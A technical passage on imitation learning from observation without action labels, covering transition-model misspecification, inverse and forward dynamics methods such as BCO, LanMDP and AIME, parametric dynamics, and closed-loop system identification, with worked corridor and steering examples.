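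The second set of experiments compared the distance-dependent process with three earlier methods. The maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods infer a reward function and then plan behaviour to earn that reward. The expectation-maximisation method, from the same research group, infers a policy directly but assumes it is deterministic. The researchers converted the plane into a grid of 441 states with eight actions, increased the noise to 1, and used trajectories of ten steps.

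Neither reward-based method could reproduce the agent's circling, because no simple reward for being in particular states makes an agent circle. The expectation-maximisation method captured the general trend but not the randomness of the expert's choices. As Šošić and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favoured the new algorithm, since the expert violated the assumptions of the other three methods.

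They then tried an expert that suited the competing methods. Each state had a 1% chance of containing a reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy for collecting these rewards. The reward-based methods also received the discount factor of 0.9, which determines how much less a later reward counts. With few demonstrations, the maximum-margin method beat the others. With many, the two methods that infer a policy directly had lower errors and varied less between runs. A correct assumption about the expert's goals can therefore make up for scarce data, but this advantage disappears as demonstrations accumulate.

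### A wrong floor

All these results depend on a correct transition model. Suppose moves in the corridor succeed 90% of the time, but the imitator assumes a success rate of q. It then infers that the expert chooses left with probability (0.7 + q − 1)/(2q − 1). The last column of the table gives the share of leftward steps if the imitator follows this policy on the real floor.

| Assumed success rate | Inferred probability of choosing left | Imitator's leftward steps |
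|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.75 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | no valid policy |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 30% |

At a success rate of 0.6, even an expert who always chose left would step left only 60% of the time. Matching the recordings would require choosing left with probability 1.5, which is impossible, so the recordings rule out this assumption. The other wrong assumptions fit the recordings perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the error. In the last row, the imitator has the controls almost exactly backwards. It attributes most leftward steps to failed attempts to go right. It predicts the expert's path without error but moves the wrong way when it acts.

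In general, some policy fits if and only if the observed probabilities are a weighted average of the columns of T_s, with weights between 0 and 1. In cell 5, this means the observed share must lie between q and 1 − q, so the recordings rule out every assumed rate between 0.3 and 0.7 and no others. An imitator that overestimates how reliable the controls are therefore cannot detect its mistake from this cell.

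Errors in the model are easier to detect when there are many more outcomes than actions. If the agent has two actions but can land in any of five cells, the weighted averages of the two columns form only a line segment in the four-dimensional space of distributions. Most errors would put the observed distribution off that segment. Adding actions to the model makes errors harder to detect, because each new column enlarges the set of distributions the model can match.

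Detecting a wrong rate also takes data. If the assumed rate is 0.65 and the agent has left cell 5 only 100 times, an observed share of 0.7 is about one standard error above the assumed rate, which could easily be chance. If the agent has left the cell 10,000 times, the same share is more than ten standard errors above it.

The sampler does not automatically flag a wrong transition model. It draws policies from a Dirichlet distribution, whose probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so with an assumed rate of 0.6 it settles near "always left" and never returns the impossible value 1.5. To detect the error, the engineer has to compare the model's predicted share, 60%, with the observed 70%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* similarly replaces any negative estimate of how common a disease is with zero. A slightly negative estimate may just be sampling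 error, but a strongly negative one suggests that the assumed accuracy of the test is wrong, and replacing both with zero hides which of them occurred.

Some recorded steps may be impossible under the assumed model. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) considers an imitator whose dynamics differ from the expert's, so that in some states no action takes the imitator to the expert's next state. The sampler would give every action zero weight at such a step. Models with Gaussian noise hide the problem because they give every step at least a tiny probability.

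How to treat a demonstrated step that the imitator cannot perform depends on the imitator's goal. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses a robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it can perform, and gives the infeasible ones less influence on its training. This is sensible when a slow robot is trying to imitate a fast one. If the goal is instead to infer which actions the fast robot chose, the imitator needs the fast robot's transition model, and the steps that the slow robot cannot perform are still good evidence.

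### One-step inference and planning

Šošić and colleagues argue that their algorithm can work with an imperfect transition model as long as the model is accurate enough to give local information about the actions. The algorithm processes the recording one step at a time. Methods that plan ahead, by contrast, apply the model repeatedly, so small errors can build up and lead to consistently wrong policies.

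We have good reason to expect a difference. If every state has its own policy, the estimate for cell 5 depends only on the transition model for cell 5, so an error about cell 17 does not affect it. A planner's choice in cell 5, however, may depend on whether the route through cell 17 is passable. When states share policies, an error about one state can affect the estimates for others, but only within the same cluster.

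Near the true values in the corridor, an error of 0.01 in the assumed success rate changes the one-step estimate of the policy by only about 0.006. The effect grows as the actions become harder to tell apart. On a floor where moves succeed 51% of the time, an expert who chooses left with probability 0.75 steps left 50.5% of the time. An imitator that assumed a success rate of 50.5% instead of 51% would conclude that the expert always chooses left. The model's error therefore has to be small relative to the difference between the actions' effects.

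Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, put a limit on the harm for a planning method. They study a learner that looks for a reward under which its own behaviour would match how often the expert visits each state, while its dynamics differ from the expert's. The resulting loss of reward is at most

γ R d / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward per step in absolute value, and d measures the difference between the two transition models. (To get d, add up the differences between the next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.) If one floor has a success rate of 0.9 and the other 0.8, d is 0.2. With γ = 0.9 the bound is then 18R, while the largest loss that is possible at all is 20R. The guarantee therefore means little unless the models agree closely.

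Their worked example shows how such a loss can arise. An agent starts in a neutral state and moves to either a good state worth +1 per step or a bad state worth −1 per step, then stays there forever. The expert always chooses the action that leads to the good state, but this action fails with probability ε in the expert's world and never fails in the learner's. The learner sees the expert end up in the bad state a fraction ε of the time, and can match this only by choosing the bad state on purpose that often. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the learner gives up 1.8 of the 9 units of reward it could have had.

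A one-step method with the learner's transition model would make this mistake too, since it would also have to explain the failures as choices, so planning is not the cause. The error is the same as assuming perfect moves in the corridor. The loss is large because one bad choice has permanent consequences, which would hurt a policy from one-step inference just as much. Inferring actions one step at a time keeps model errors from spreading during inference, but it does not stop their effects from building up when the imitator acts.

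Viano and colleagues reduce the loss by training the learner against an opponent that occasionally takes over and makes the worst available move. In the example, if the opponent takes over with probability ε, the learner can attribute the expert's failures to the opponent and infer that the expert always chose the good state, which eliminates the loss. In simulated grid worlds, the standard method did worse as the expert's dynamics became noisier, while the version with an opponent stayed close to an ideal learner that knew the true reward. It sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. The engineer has to choose how often the opponent takes over based on how wrong the transition model is.

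The researchers also give a condition for when some policy in the learner's world can match the expert's visits. It requires a set of linear equations to have a solution, but doesn't require the solution to consist of probabilities between 0 and 1. A corridor with an assumed success rate of 0.6 could meet this condition with a "probability" of 1.5, so the condition misses some cases where no policy fits.

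In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the clearest evidence that reward-based methods are more fragile. They prove that, for the standard models of how rewards lead to behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the transition model removes any useful guarantee about the inferred reward. They cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance between two rewards.

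When a reward depends on the outcome of a move, a small error in the transition model can greatly change the reward's average value. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent receives 1,000 units for a success and loses 9,000 for a failure. The average is zero, so adding this reward would not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises its average reward. If the true success rate is 89%, the average is −100, which may outweigh everything else the agent cares about. An observer who assumes 90% cannot tell whether the expert's reward contains such a term. If the actions have clearly different effects, however, a small enough error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred policy.

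This is a worst-case result, and it matters less for imitation. Skalse and Abate note that an imitator can use a reward that does not reflect the expert's real intentions, as long as it produces the right behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that restricting the possible rewards, for example to those that reward only a single transition, may restore some robustness. The restriction helps only if the expert's true reward satisfies it.

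### The robustness test

Šošić and colleagues tested their claim on the grid world with the reward-seeking expert. They gave each method 1,000 trajectories and a transition model that was wrong in two ways. The model had 24 directions of movement, to simulate assuming a generous set of actions without knowing the expert's real ones. They also multiplied every transition probability by a random factor and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A perturbation strength between 0 and 1 controlled how far the factors could vary from 1. At strength 0 they all equal 1, at 0.5 they range from about 0.41 to 2.41, and at 1 they can be arbitrarily close to zero or arbitrarily large.

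The new algorithm was less sensitive to these errors than the reward-based methods, and its results varied less. The researchers could no longer meaningfully compare the inferred policy with the true one, because the two involved different sets of actions, so they compared predictions of the next state instead. They derived the expert's predictions from the true policy and the true transition model, and each method's predictions from its learned policy and the wrong model it had used.

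A method can get a perfect score on this test with the wrong policy. In the corridor, an imitator that assumes a success rate of 0.8 predicts exactly 70% leftward steps, and so does the one with the controls almost reversed. The inferred policy compensates for the error in the transition model, and the score measures how well it does so. The new algorithm can compensate more easily because it can choose any mixture of 24 actions, whereas the reward-based methods can use only behaviour that is worthwhile under some reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the algorithm's predictions tolerate errors in the model, but does not show whether its policies do. If the researchers had kept the expert's own actions and perturbed only the probabilities, they could have compared the policies too.

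The random perturbations may also have been easier to handle than the errors engineers usually face. An algorithm that shares a policy across many states can average out independent errors. If the assumed success rate is 0.8 in half the cells and 1.0 in the other half, the separate estimates are 0.83 and 0.70, and their average of 0.77 is close to the true value of 0.75. If a worn motor or a wrong estimate of friction makes the assumed rate 0.8 everywhere, the estimate is 0.83 in every cell, and adding cells or recordings will not correct it.

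## Learning the transition model from separate experience with known actions

An imitator that can act in the corridor can measure the success rate, whereas more recordings of the expert cannot correct a wrong estimate of it. In cell 5 the imitator chooses "left" 100 times and lands in cell 4 on 90 of them, then tests "right" the same way. Because it records its own actions, each attempt yields a complete triple (s, a, s'). It estimates T(s'|s,a) by dividing the number of times action a led from s to s' by the number of times it tried a in s. The estimate does not depend on the expert, or on how often the imitator picks each action, as long as it tries them all. The imitator then holds T fixed and solves for the expert's policy from the state-only demonstrations.

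With a hundred attempts at each action, the two estimated probabilities have standard errors of 0.03, and these add an error of about 0.03 to the inferred policy. More attempts reduce this error. The method assumes that the actions have the same effects for the imitator as for the expert.

Separate experience can also help when the expert's actions are recorded. In *Offline Imitation Learning upon Arbitrary Demonstrations by Pre-Training Dynamics Representations*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025) first learn features of the dynamics from any action-labelled data. A single expert trajectory is then enough for some simulated robots. The recorded actions already made the expert's policy identifiable, so the extra data only reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

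### Labelling the expert's steps with an inverse model

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used the imitator's experience to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from a state and the state that followed. Their method has four steps:

1. The imitator acts at random and records its triples.
2. A neural network learns from these triples to predict the action from the two states.
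3. The network labels every step of the expert's recordings with the most probable action.
4. The imitator applies ordinary behavioural cloning to the labelled recordings.

The network uses only the part of the state that describes the agent's body, such as the joint angles of an arm but not the position of its target, so one inverse model can be used for many tasks. The exploration can be finished before any demonstration is available. It took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Two rival methods needed at least 40 times as many interactions to perform as well, even though they had the expert's actions.

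However, by the Bayes' rule calculation in the previous section, an inverse model depends on the explorer's policy as well as the dynamics. If the imitator explores cell 5 by choosing left and right equally often, its inverse model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 after a leftward step and 0.1 after a rightward one. Labelling each step with its most probable action and then cloning gives a 0.7 probability of choosing left, instead of the correct 0.75. This is the same policy as in the explanation where moves never fail, even though the imitator's own records contain many failed moves. Drawing the labels at random with the model's probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which is even further from 0.75.

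Torabi and colleagues also describe an iterative version, in which the imitator tries out its new policy, adds the resulting triples to its data, retrains the inverse model and relabels the demonstrations. If the imitator drew the labels at random and trained each inverse model on only the latest triples, the estimate in the corridor would rise from 0.66 to 0.72 and eventually to 0.75. The published algorithm uses the most probable label instead, and the estimate stays at 0.7. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* points out that the method has no guarantee because of this dependence on the policy.

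Behavioural cloning from observation had mixed results in later tests. In that paper's experiments, it scored 4,557 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, against the expert's 5,989, but only 563 on Ant, against the expert's 5,747. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, tested the iterative version on four robots in four environments each, and it learned a good policy in only two of the sixteen cases. They suspect that the inverse model was hard to learn and that cloning let small errors build up.

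### Learning the policy and the dynamics together

A forward model does not depend on the explorer's habits in this way. *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy and a forward model at the same time and treats the expert's actions as hidden variables. In its model, LanMDP, the policy can depend on earlier states as well as the current one, while the next state depends only on the current state and action.

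If the two networks only had to make the demonstrations probable, the transition model could absorb the expert's choices. Qin and colleagues therefore let the imitator act from time to time and add the likelihood of its own triples. The composite objective is

L(π, T) = Σ log P(expert's states | π, T) + Σ log T(s'|s,a),

where the first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the imitator's triples. Without the second sum, they write, the agent "would be purely hallucinating based on the demonstrations".

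The four explanations of the corridor give the first sum the same value but differ in the second. Suppose the imitator has tried each action a hundred times in cell 5, with 90 successes each. The second sum is then about 12 lower under the single-minded explanation than under the slippery floor, because the single-minded explanation gives "left" a success rate of only 0.7. It is 37 lower under the coin-tossing explanation. The perfect-moves explanation is ruled out because the imitator has seen moves fail.

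Joint training still lets the demonstrations influence the transition model. If the expert's floor is less slippery than the imitator's, the recordings might show 9,900 leftward steps out of 10,000. No policy can produce that share with a success rate of 0.9. The composite objective is then highest for an expert who always chooses left and a success rate of (9,900 + 90)/(10,000 + 100), or 0.989, because the 10,000 demonstrated steps far outnumber the imitator's 100 trials. In a cell where the imitator has no triples, the second sum is empty and, as before, an unrestricted transition model can fit the demonstrations under any policy.

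To update the policy, the algorithm draws candidate actions from the current policy at each step of the demonstration and weights them by T(s'|s,a). It then makes the actions with large weights more probable. This again applies Bayes' rule, but with a learned transition model. Qin and colleagues chose this method over backpropagating through the forward model to the action, which can work badly when several actions have the same effect.

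LanMDP was tested on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using ten expert trajectories per task with the actions removed. For the two hardest tasks, the imitator first took 200,000 random steps to train the transition model. LanMDP did better than the other state-only methods and roughly matched behavioural cloning with the true actions. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 3,045 against 3,083 for cloning, and on the two-legged Walker2d it scored 1,753 against 1,840. It fell short of the expert only on Walker2d. These are the best scores during training, so they overstate the typical performance of a method whose scores fluctuate. They also measure how well the imitator performs the task, so they are only indirect evidence that it inferred the expert's actions.

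### Inferring actions through a frozen model

*Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2023) introduces AIME, which first trains a world model on the agent's own action-labelled experience. The world model is a network that predicts a sequence of observations from a sequence of actions. AIME then freezes it, so the demonstrations cannot alter the transition model. In the second phase, a policy generates actions for each demonstration, the world model computes how probable the recorded observations are given those actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise that probability. This phase requires no interaction with the environment.

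The researchers compared AIME with the non-iterative version of behavioural cloning from observation on two simulated bodies, Walker and Cheetah. The agent had 1,000 trajectories of its own experience, mostly from learning other tasks, and 100 from the expert. On Walker, AIME did much better whether it received the full state, the positions alone or camera images. With images, it did about as well as behavioural cloning from observation did with the full state. On Cheetah, AIME had a clear advantage only when the observations were incomplete. In a test on Walker with few demonstrations, AIME also beat cloning with the expert's true actions, because its world model had already learned a good deal from other tasks.

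Adding an explicit inverse model to the same world model worked less well than AIME's search for actions. Zhang and colleagues think forward models generalise better than inverse models, partly because predicting whole sequences of observations makes fuller use of the data.

Freezing the model does not ensure that it is right. With camera images, the actions that AIME inferred eventually made the demonstrations more probable under the model than the expert's true actions did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the world model. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore not enough to show that the inferred actions are correct.

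### Why matching state changes is no exception

Some methods learn from state-only demonstrations without estimating a transition model or an inverse model. The best known is generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which adapts GAIL, an earlier method that requires the expert's actions. GAIfO trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's state pairs (s, s') from the imitator's. It rewards the imitator when its pairs look like the expert's, and updates the imitator's policy to increase that reward.

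Suppose the imitator in cell 5 chooses left with probability 0.7. It then steps left 66% of the time, while the expert does so 70% of the time. Burnwal and colleagues explain that an ideal discriminator provides the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the imitator's, which can serve as the reward. The reward is log(0.70/0.66), about 0.06, for a leftward step and log(0.30/0.34), about −0.13, for a rightward step. Choosing left more often increases the imitator's expected reward until the probability reaches 0.75, where both rewards are zero.

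The imitator has solved the equation for P(s'|s) by trial and error. It didn't need to write down T, because each step it took on the floor followed the correct T. In a simulator, each step follows the simulator's dynamics instead, and if these differ from the expert's, the inferred policy has the same bias as with any other wrong fixed model. Without an environment or a simulator, the imitator would have no state pairs of its own to compare with the expert's.

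Such methods long needed too much interaction to be used on real robots. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, reduced the amount by combining a learned reward of this kind with a learned world model. Their robot records its own triples, learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and uses the predictions to plan movements that score well under the learned reward. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up an object and place it elsewhere with 82% success, against 12% for behavioural cloning from the same number of demonstrations with action labels. The 82% is for the best saved version, and the last version reached 68%. A variant without the world model and planning never succeeded on the real robot. On a block-pushing task, the robot reached 63% success using images from a single external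 camera, while cloning reached 26%.

Han and colleagues train the world model to predict the robot's observations without regard to the task, so the model can carry over to a new task. After learning to push a block one way, the robot needed 60 attempts instead of 140 to reach its best performance at pushing it the other way. The robot also kept its old policy and reward in that test, so the speedup cannot be attributed to the world model alone.

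### What the imitator loses without the expert's actions

Even if expert and imitator share the same dynamics, matching state pairs is not the same as matching choices. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* proves an exact relation between the two:

D(a|s,s') = D(s,a) − D(s,s').

Each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the imitator's distribution is from the expert's and is zero only if they agree. D(s,a) compares their state-action pairs, and D(s,s') compares their pairs of successive states. Subtracting D(s,s') from D(s,a) gives the inverse dynamics disagreement, D(a|s,s'), which measures how much the two differ in the actions behind the same state change. This difference is never negative, so an imitator that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches its state changes, but one that matches the state changes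 may not match the actions.

In cell 5, an imitator with a policy of 0.70 differs from an expert with 0.75 by 0.0064 in its actions, but by only 0.0037 in its steps. The signal is weaker without actions, but it still leads to the right policy, because the difference in actions falls to zero as the steps match. If two actions have the same effect, like walking left and shuffling left in the previous section, the actions can still differ when the steps match. Suppose the expert always goes left, walking 90% of the time and shuffling 10%. An imitator that does each half the time matches every state change, yet its actions differ from the expert's by 0.51.

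The pattern also held in a grid world where the agent could reach a neighbouring square in several ways, such as walking or jumping. GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward when there was only one way to make each move, and the gap between them grew as the number of ways increased.

The proposed remedy rewards the imitator for acting as randomly as possible while matching the expert's state changes, which minimises an upper bound on the disagreement. On Hopper, it scored 3,301, compared with 1,021 for GAIfO, and roughly matched GAIL, which uses the expert's actions. On Ant, it scored 2,800, compared with −1,415 for GAIfO and 5,509 for GAIL. But the imitator still cannot learn which of two equivalent actions the expert preferred. In the walking and shuffling example, the remedy produces the even split that differs from the expert by 0.51.

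Whether this loss matters depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by watching how hard a person is pushing against a wall, and that the same problem arises with their simulated robots when a joint locks. Someone who wants to know how hard the expert pushed needs a force sensor, but Zhang and colleagues want a sequence of actions that produces the same result, and they consider it an advantage that these actions can differ from the expert's.

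### The cost and coverage of experience

Learning by acting can be slow or dangerous. Torabi and colleagues note that a self-driving car exploring on city streets might endanger lives, and recommend collecting the experience beforehand in a safer place. Han and colleagues restricted their robot's workspace because the learning algorithm did nothing to keep the robot safe. They also needed a person to put the objects back between attempts. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) tries to reduce interaction with the environment by first learning latent actions from the demonstrations, then matching them to real actions.

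Large video collections can supply some general knowledge of how scenes change, but the robot still has to connect that knowledge to its own controls. *MoWM* (2025) describes two common ways to do this with a pretrained world model. An inverse dynamics model can turn predicted states into actions, though engineers often have to adapt it to each robot. The robot can also simulate many action sequences in a world model that takes actions as input and choose the best one, but this is slower and less accurate.

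The experience must also cover the states that the expert visits. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, an imitator that starts at the right-hand end and chooses left and right equally often needs about a million steps to reach the other end. An expert that steps left 70% of the time gets there in about 2,500, so the demonstrations may mostly pass through cells where the imitator has never tested an action. The gap can be much wider in a physical task, since a robot that moves its joints at random may never stand up.

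AIME's failures show the effect. When its world model had learned from random movements and camera images, training on demonstrations of standing and walking did not converge. On demonstrations of running, the inferred actions moved further from the true ones during training. In a separate test on Cheetah, AIME scored 9 out of 100 with random experience and 31 with experience from a partly trained agent, although the second dataset was also twice as large.

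The imitator can widen its coverage by collecting more triples as it improves, because a better policy takes it closer to the states the expert visits. LanMDP and the iterative version of behavioural cloning from observation both do this. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* (2024) extends AIME the same way, retraining the world model on a mixture of the original experience and new episodes. The extension loses AIME's advantage of needing no interaction after the demonstration.

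Published results may make coverage look easier than it is. In *Value from Observations*, Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) criticise research on imitation from observation for relying on idealised data sets, which mostly combine very good with very poor behaviour. They study more varied mixtures, closer to what a robot would collect as it gradually improves.

### An expert with a different body or environment

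All these methods use the imitator's experience as evidence about the expert's dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues warn that this is unrealistic even for two robots of the same make, because mechanical faults, a low battery, a heavier load or a different floor surface can change how a robot moves.

Gangwani and Peng measured in simulation how much a change in dynamics harms imitation. They recorded one state-only demonstration of 1,000 steps from each expert, then halved the gravity, doubled the density of the robot's body or tripled the friction in its joints before training the imitator. In low gravity, GAIfO's score fell from 5,082 to 1,518 on HalfCheetah and from 3,452 to 594 on Ant. With the denser body, the score of a version of GAIL that compares single states instead of pairs fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah. However, GAIfO scored higher on Walker2d with extra friction than without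 it.

Their own algorithm, I2L, copes better with different dynamics. It keeps the imitator's five trajectories whose states most resemble the expert's, and trains the imitator to copy them. The imitator produced these trajectories, so their actions are known and it can perform them. As the imitator improves, better trajectories replace the old ones. I2L scored 4,155 on HalfCheetah in low gravity and 1,617 on Ant, compared with 5,240 and 3,320 without the change. It compares which states the imitator and the expert visit rather than how they move between states. Visited states are easier to match under different dynamics, but they are weaker evidence about the expert's choices.

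I2L is designed to reproduce the expert's path, which may require a different policy when the imitator's dynamics differ from the expert's. The imitator would need triples from the expert's environment to infer the expert's own policy.

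## Restricting the transition model to a parametric family

An imitator that cannot experiment in the expert's environment may still know the general form of its dynamics. For example, an engineer who films cars knows that they obey the laws of motion, but not how heavy each car is or how well its tyres grip. The engineer can write the transition model as a formula with a few unknown numbers, called parameters, and estimate them together with the policy. This assumes less than a fully known transition model but far more than an unrestricted one. There are far fewer unknowns than in the unrestricted case, but the policy may still not be identifiable.

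### One slip rate for the whole corridor

Suppose every move in the corridor fails with the same unknown probability e, in every cell and in both directions. If the expert chooses left in cell s with probability π_s, the share of leftward steps from that cell is

p_s = (1 − e)π_s + e(1 − π_s) = (1 − 2e)π_s + e.

Let the slip rate e be below 0.5, since a higher rate would only swap the names of the two actions everywhere. Suppose the agent steps left on 70% of its visits to cell 5, 90% to cell 6 and 40% to cell 7. Solving the equation for π_s gives a policy for each possible slip rate.

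| Slip rate e | Chooses left in cell 5 | Chooses left in cell 6 | Chooses left in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.36 |

The last row is impossible because it contains a probability above 1. Any slip rate from 0 to 0.1 fits the recordings perfectly, so the policy in cell 5 lies between 0.70 and 0.75. With an unrestricted transition model it could be anything from 0 to 1.

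The three cells give three observed numbers for four unknowns. Each additional cell adds one observed number and one unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are observed numbers. More cells can still narrow the range of possible values, because e cannot exceed the share of steps in the less common direction in any cell. If the agent steps left on 97% of its visits to some cell, e is at most 0.03 and the policy in cell 5 is at most 0.71.

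The observer can recover e and the policy if they also know that the expert is deterministic in cell 6. The 10% of rightward steps there must then all be slips, so e is 0.1 and the policy in cell 5 is 0.75. It would also be enough to know that the expert is deterministic in one of the three cells, without knowing which. If it were cell 5, e would be 0.3, and no policy could then produce 90% leftward steps in cell 6. Cell 7 would require an e of 0.4, which fails for the same reason.

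Action labels from a single cell would also be enough. If they show that the expert chooses left 95% of the time in cell 6, e is 0.056 and the policy in cell 5 is 0.725. A known difference in slip rate between two cells where the expert uses the same policy would also be enough. Suppose a wet cell has twice the slip rate of a dry one, and the expert moves left 70% of the time in the dry cell and 65% in the wet one. Doubling the slip rate lowers the share by five points, so removing slips would raise it by five points, to 75%, which is how often the expert chooses left in both cells.

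These calculations treat the observed shares as exact, but in a real recording the most extreme share may be due to chance. Suppose e is 0.1 and the expert always chooses left in a hundred cells, visiting each a hundred times. In the cell with the fewest slips, it will probably slip only about three times. An observer who treated that share as exact would conclude that e is at most 0.03 and rule out the true value. Fitting all the cells together by maximum likelihood avoids this mistake because it allows for chance variation in each cell.

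### Noise that stays the same while the policy changes

Some restrictions on the form of the dynamics identify the policy without any action labels. Hu and Xin prove this for an expert whose state is a continuous quantity, such as a governor's spending. They assume that the next state is the sum of noise and a level that depends on the current state and the action. The action may not affect the noise, and neither the levels nor the noise distribution may change over time. The expert's policy, however, must change over time, as a governor's might towards the end of a term.

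For example, suppose an expert often starts from the same point on a line and takes one of two actions. Its next position averages 1.5 early in the task and 0.5 late in the task. The variance is 1.75 in both periods, and the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, goes from −0.75 to 0.75. These six observed numbers can be used to solve for six unknowns: the average next position under each action, the two choice probabilities, and the variance and third moment of the noise. Subtracting one period's moments from the other's removes the noise. The solution has average positions of 2 and 0, and the expert chooses the action with the higher average 75% of the time early on and 25% later. We can tell which action is which by adding a further assumption, such as that effort raises the outcome.

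This method would not work in the corridor because each period yields only one number, the share of leftward steps, and a changed policy adds another unknown.

Hu and Xin applied their method to US governors and found that the probability of shirking was 31% higher in the last period of a term than in the first year. This estimate assumes that effort affects spending in the same way throughout the term. If budgets follow different rules in election years, the estimate would include that difference as a change in effort. In simulations with 10,000 agents, the method closely recovered the choice probabilities for three of the four laws of motion they tested, but all four satisfied the method's assumptions.

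### A driver who steers towards the middle

Engineers often approximate physical laws by linear equations. Let x be a list of numbers that describes the state and u a list that describes the action, and suppose that

x' = Ax + Bu + w, with u = −Kx.

The matrix A describes how the state changes without any action, B describes the effect of the action, K is the expert's policy, and w is a random disturbance. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x' = (A − BK)x + w, so state-only demonstrations reveal A − BK but not A, B and K individually.

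For a car filmed from above, x could be the distance from the middle of the lane and u the steering correction. The matrices are then single numbers a, b and k. If x halves at each step in the film, apart from the effects of random gusts of wind, then a − bk = 0.5. Each row of the table satisfies this equation.

| a | b | k | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | The offset would persist, and the driver corrects half of it |
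| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | The steering is half as effective, and the driver turns the wheel twice as far |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 | The offset would grow, and the driver corrects more of it |
| 0.5 | any value | 0 | The car returns to the middle by itself, and the driver does nothing |

The first two rows differ only in the units of steering, which is as harmless as renaming an action. The other differences matter because, for example, if the first row gives the true dynamics, an imitator that used the last row would never steer, and the gusts would carry it out of its lane.

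Recording u reveals the policy at once, because k is −u/x at any step where x is not zero. But it does not reveal the dynamics. Take any matrix M of the same size as B, and replace A by A + MK and B by B + M. The predicted next state becomes

(A + MK)x + (B + M)u = Ax + Bu + M(Kx + u),

and the last term is zero because u = −Kx. With k = 0.5, the recordings fit a car with a = 1 and b = 1, one with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, and one with a = 0.5 and b = 0, whose steering wheel is not connected to anything.

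This ambiguity affects anyone who wants to reuse the dynamics. Suppose an engineer records the first driver's steering, then films a second driver in the same car without recording the steering. The second driver's offset shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at each step, so a − bk = 0.2. The engineer can now rule out the disconnected wheel but still can't determine the second driver's k, which is 0.8 with the first pair of values and 0.71 with the second.

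### Identification in a closed loop

Control engineers call the system that chooses u the controller and the system it acts on the plant. The two form a closed loop when the controller responds to the plant's output. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) describes identifying the plant from closed-loop data as a much-studied problem of the 1970s and early 1980s. Such data are common because factories, vehicles and heating systems record their normal operation, and switching off the controller is expensive (Linköping University, *Computer Exercises in System Identification*, 2023). These engineers usually record u and want to identify the plant, whereas an imitator wants to identify the controller.

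A standard remedy is excitation, a random signal that an experimenter adds to the controller's commands. If a passenger nudges the wheel by random amounts r, then u = −kx + r, so u is no longer a fixed multiple of x. If u is recorded, a and b are identifiable. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 steps if the nudges are as large as the effect of the gusts, and 10,000 steps if they are a tenth as large.

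Excitation helps much less without a record of u. If the engineer records only x and r, they can determine b and a − bk from the equation x' = (a − bk)x + br + w, but not a and k separately. If b = 1 and a − bk = 0.5, for example, the data fit a = 1 and k = 0.5, a = 1.2 and k = 0.7, and a = 0.5 and k = 0 equally well. The driver is not steering when k = 0, so the engineer cannot even tell whether the driver is steering. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two parameters of a process are identifiable when an experimenter chooses its input, but not when a controller with an unknown parameter does.

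Engineers who want the plant often solve this by assuming that they know the controller. Phan, Juang and colleagues (1992) combine this knowledge with excitation in *System Identification from Closed-Loop Data with Known Output Feedback Dynamics*. In the car, a nudge of 1 might produce an offset of 1 at the next step and 0.5 at the one after. If k is 0.5, the driver removed 0.5 in between, so the offset would otherwise have stayed at 1, and a is 1. An imitator would have to work in the other direction, from a known a to the driver's k. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also uses excitation and a known controller, but for nonlinear plants, and warns that a strong signal relative to the noise does not by itself guarantee accuracy.

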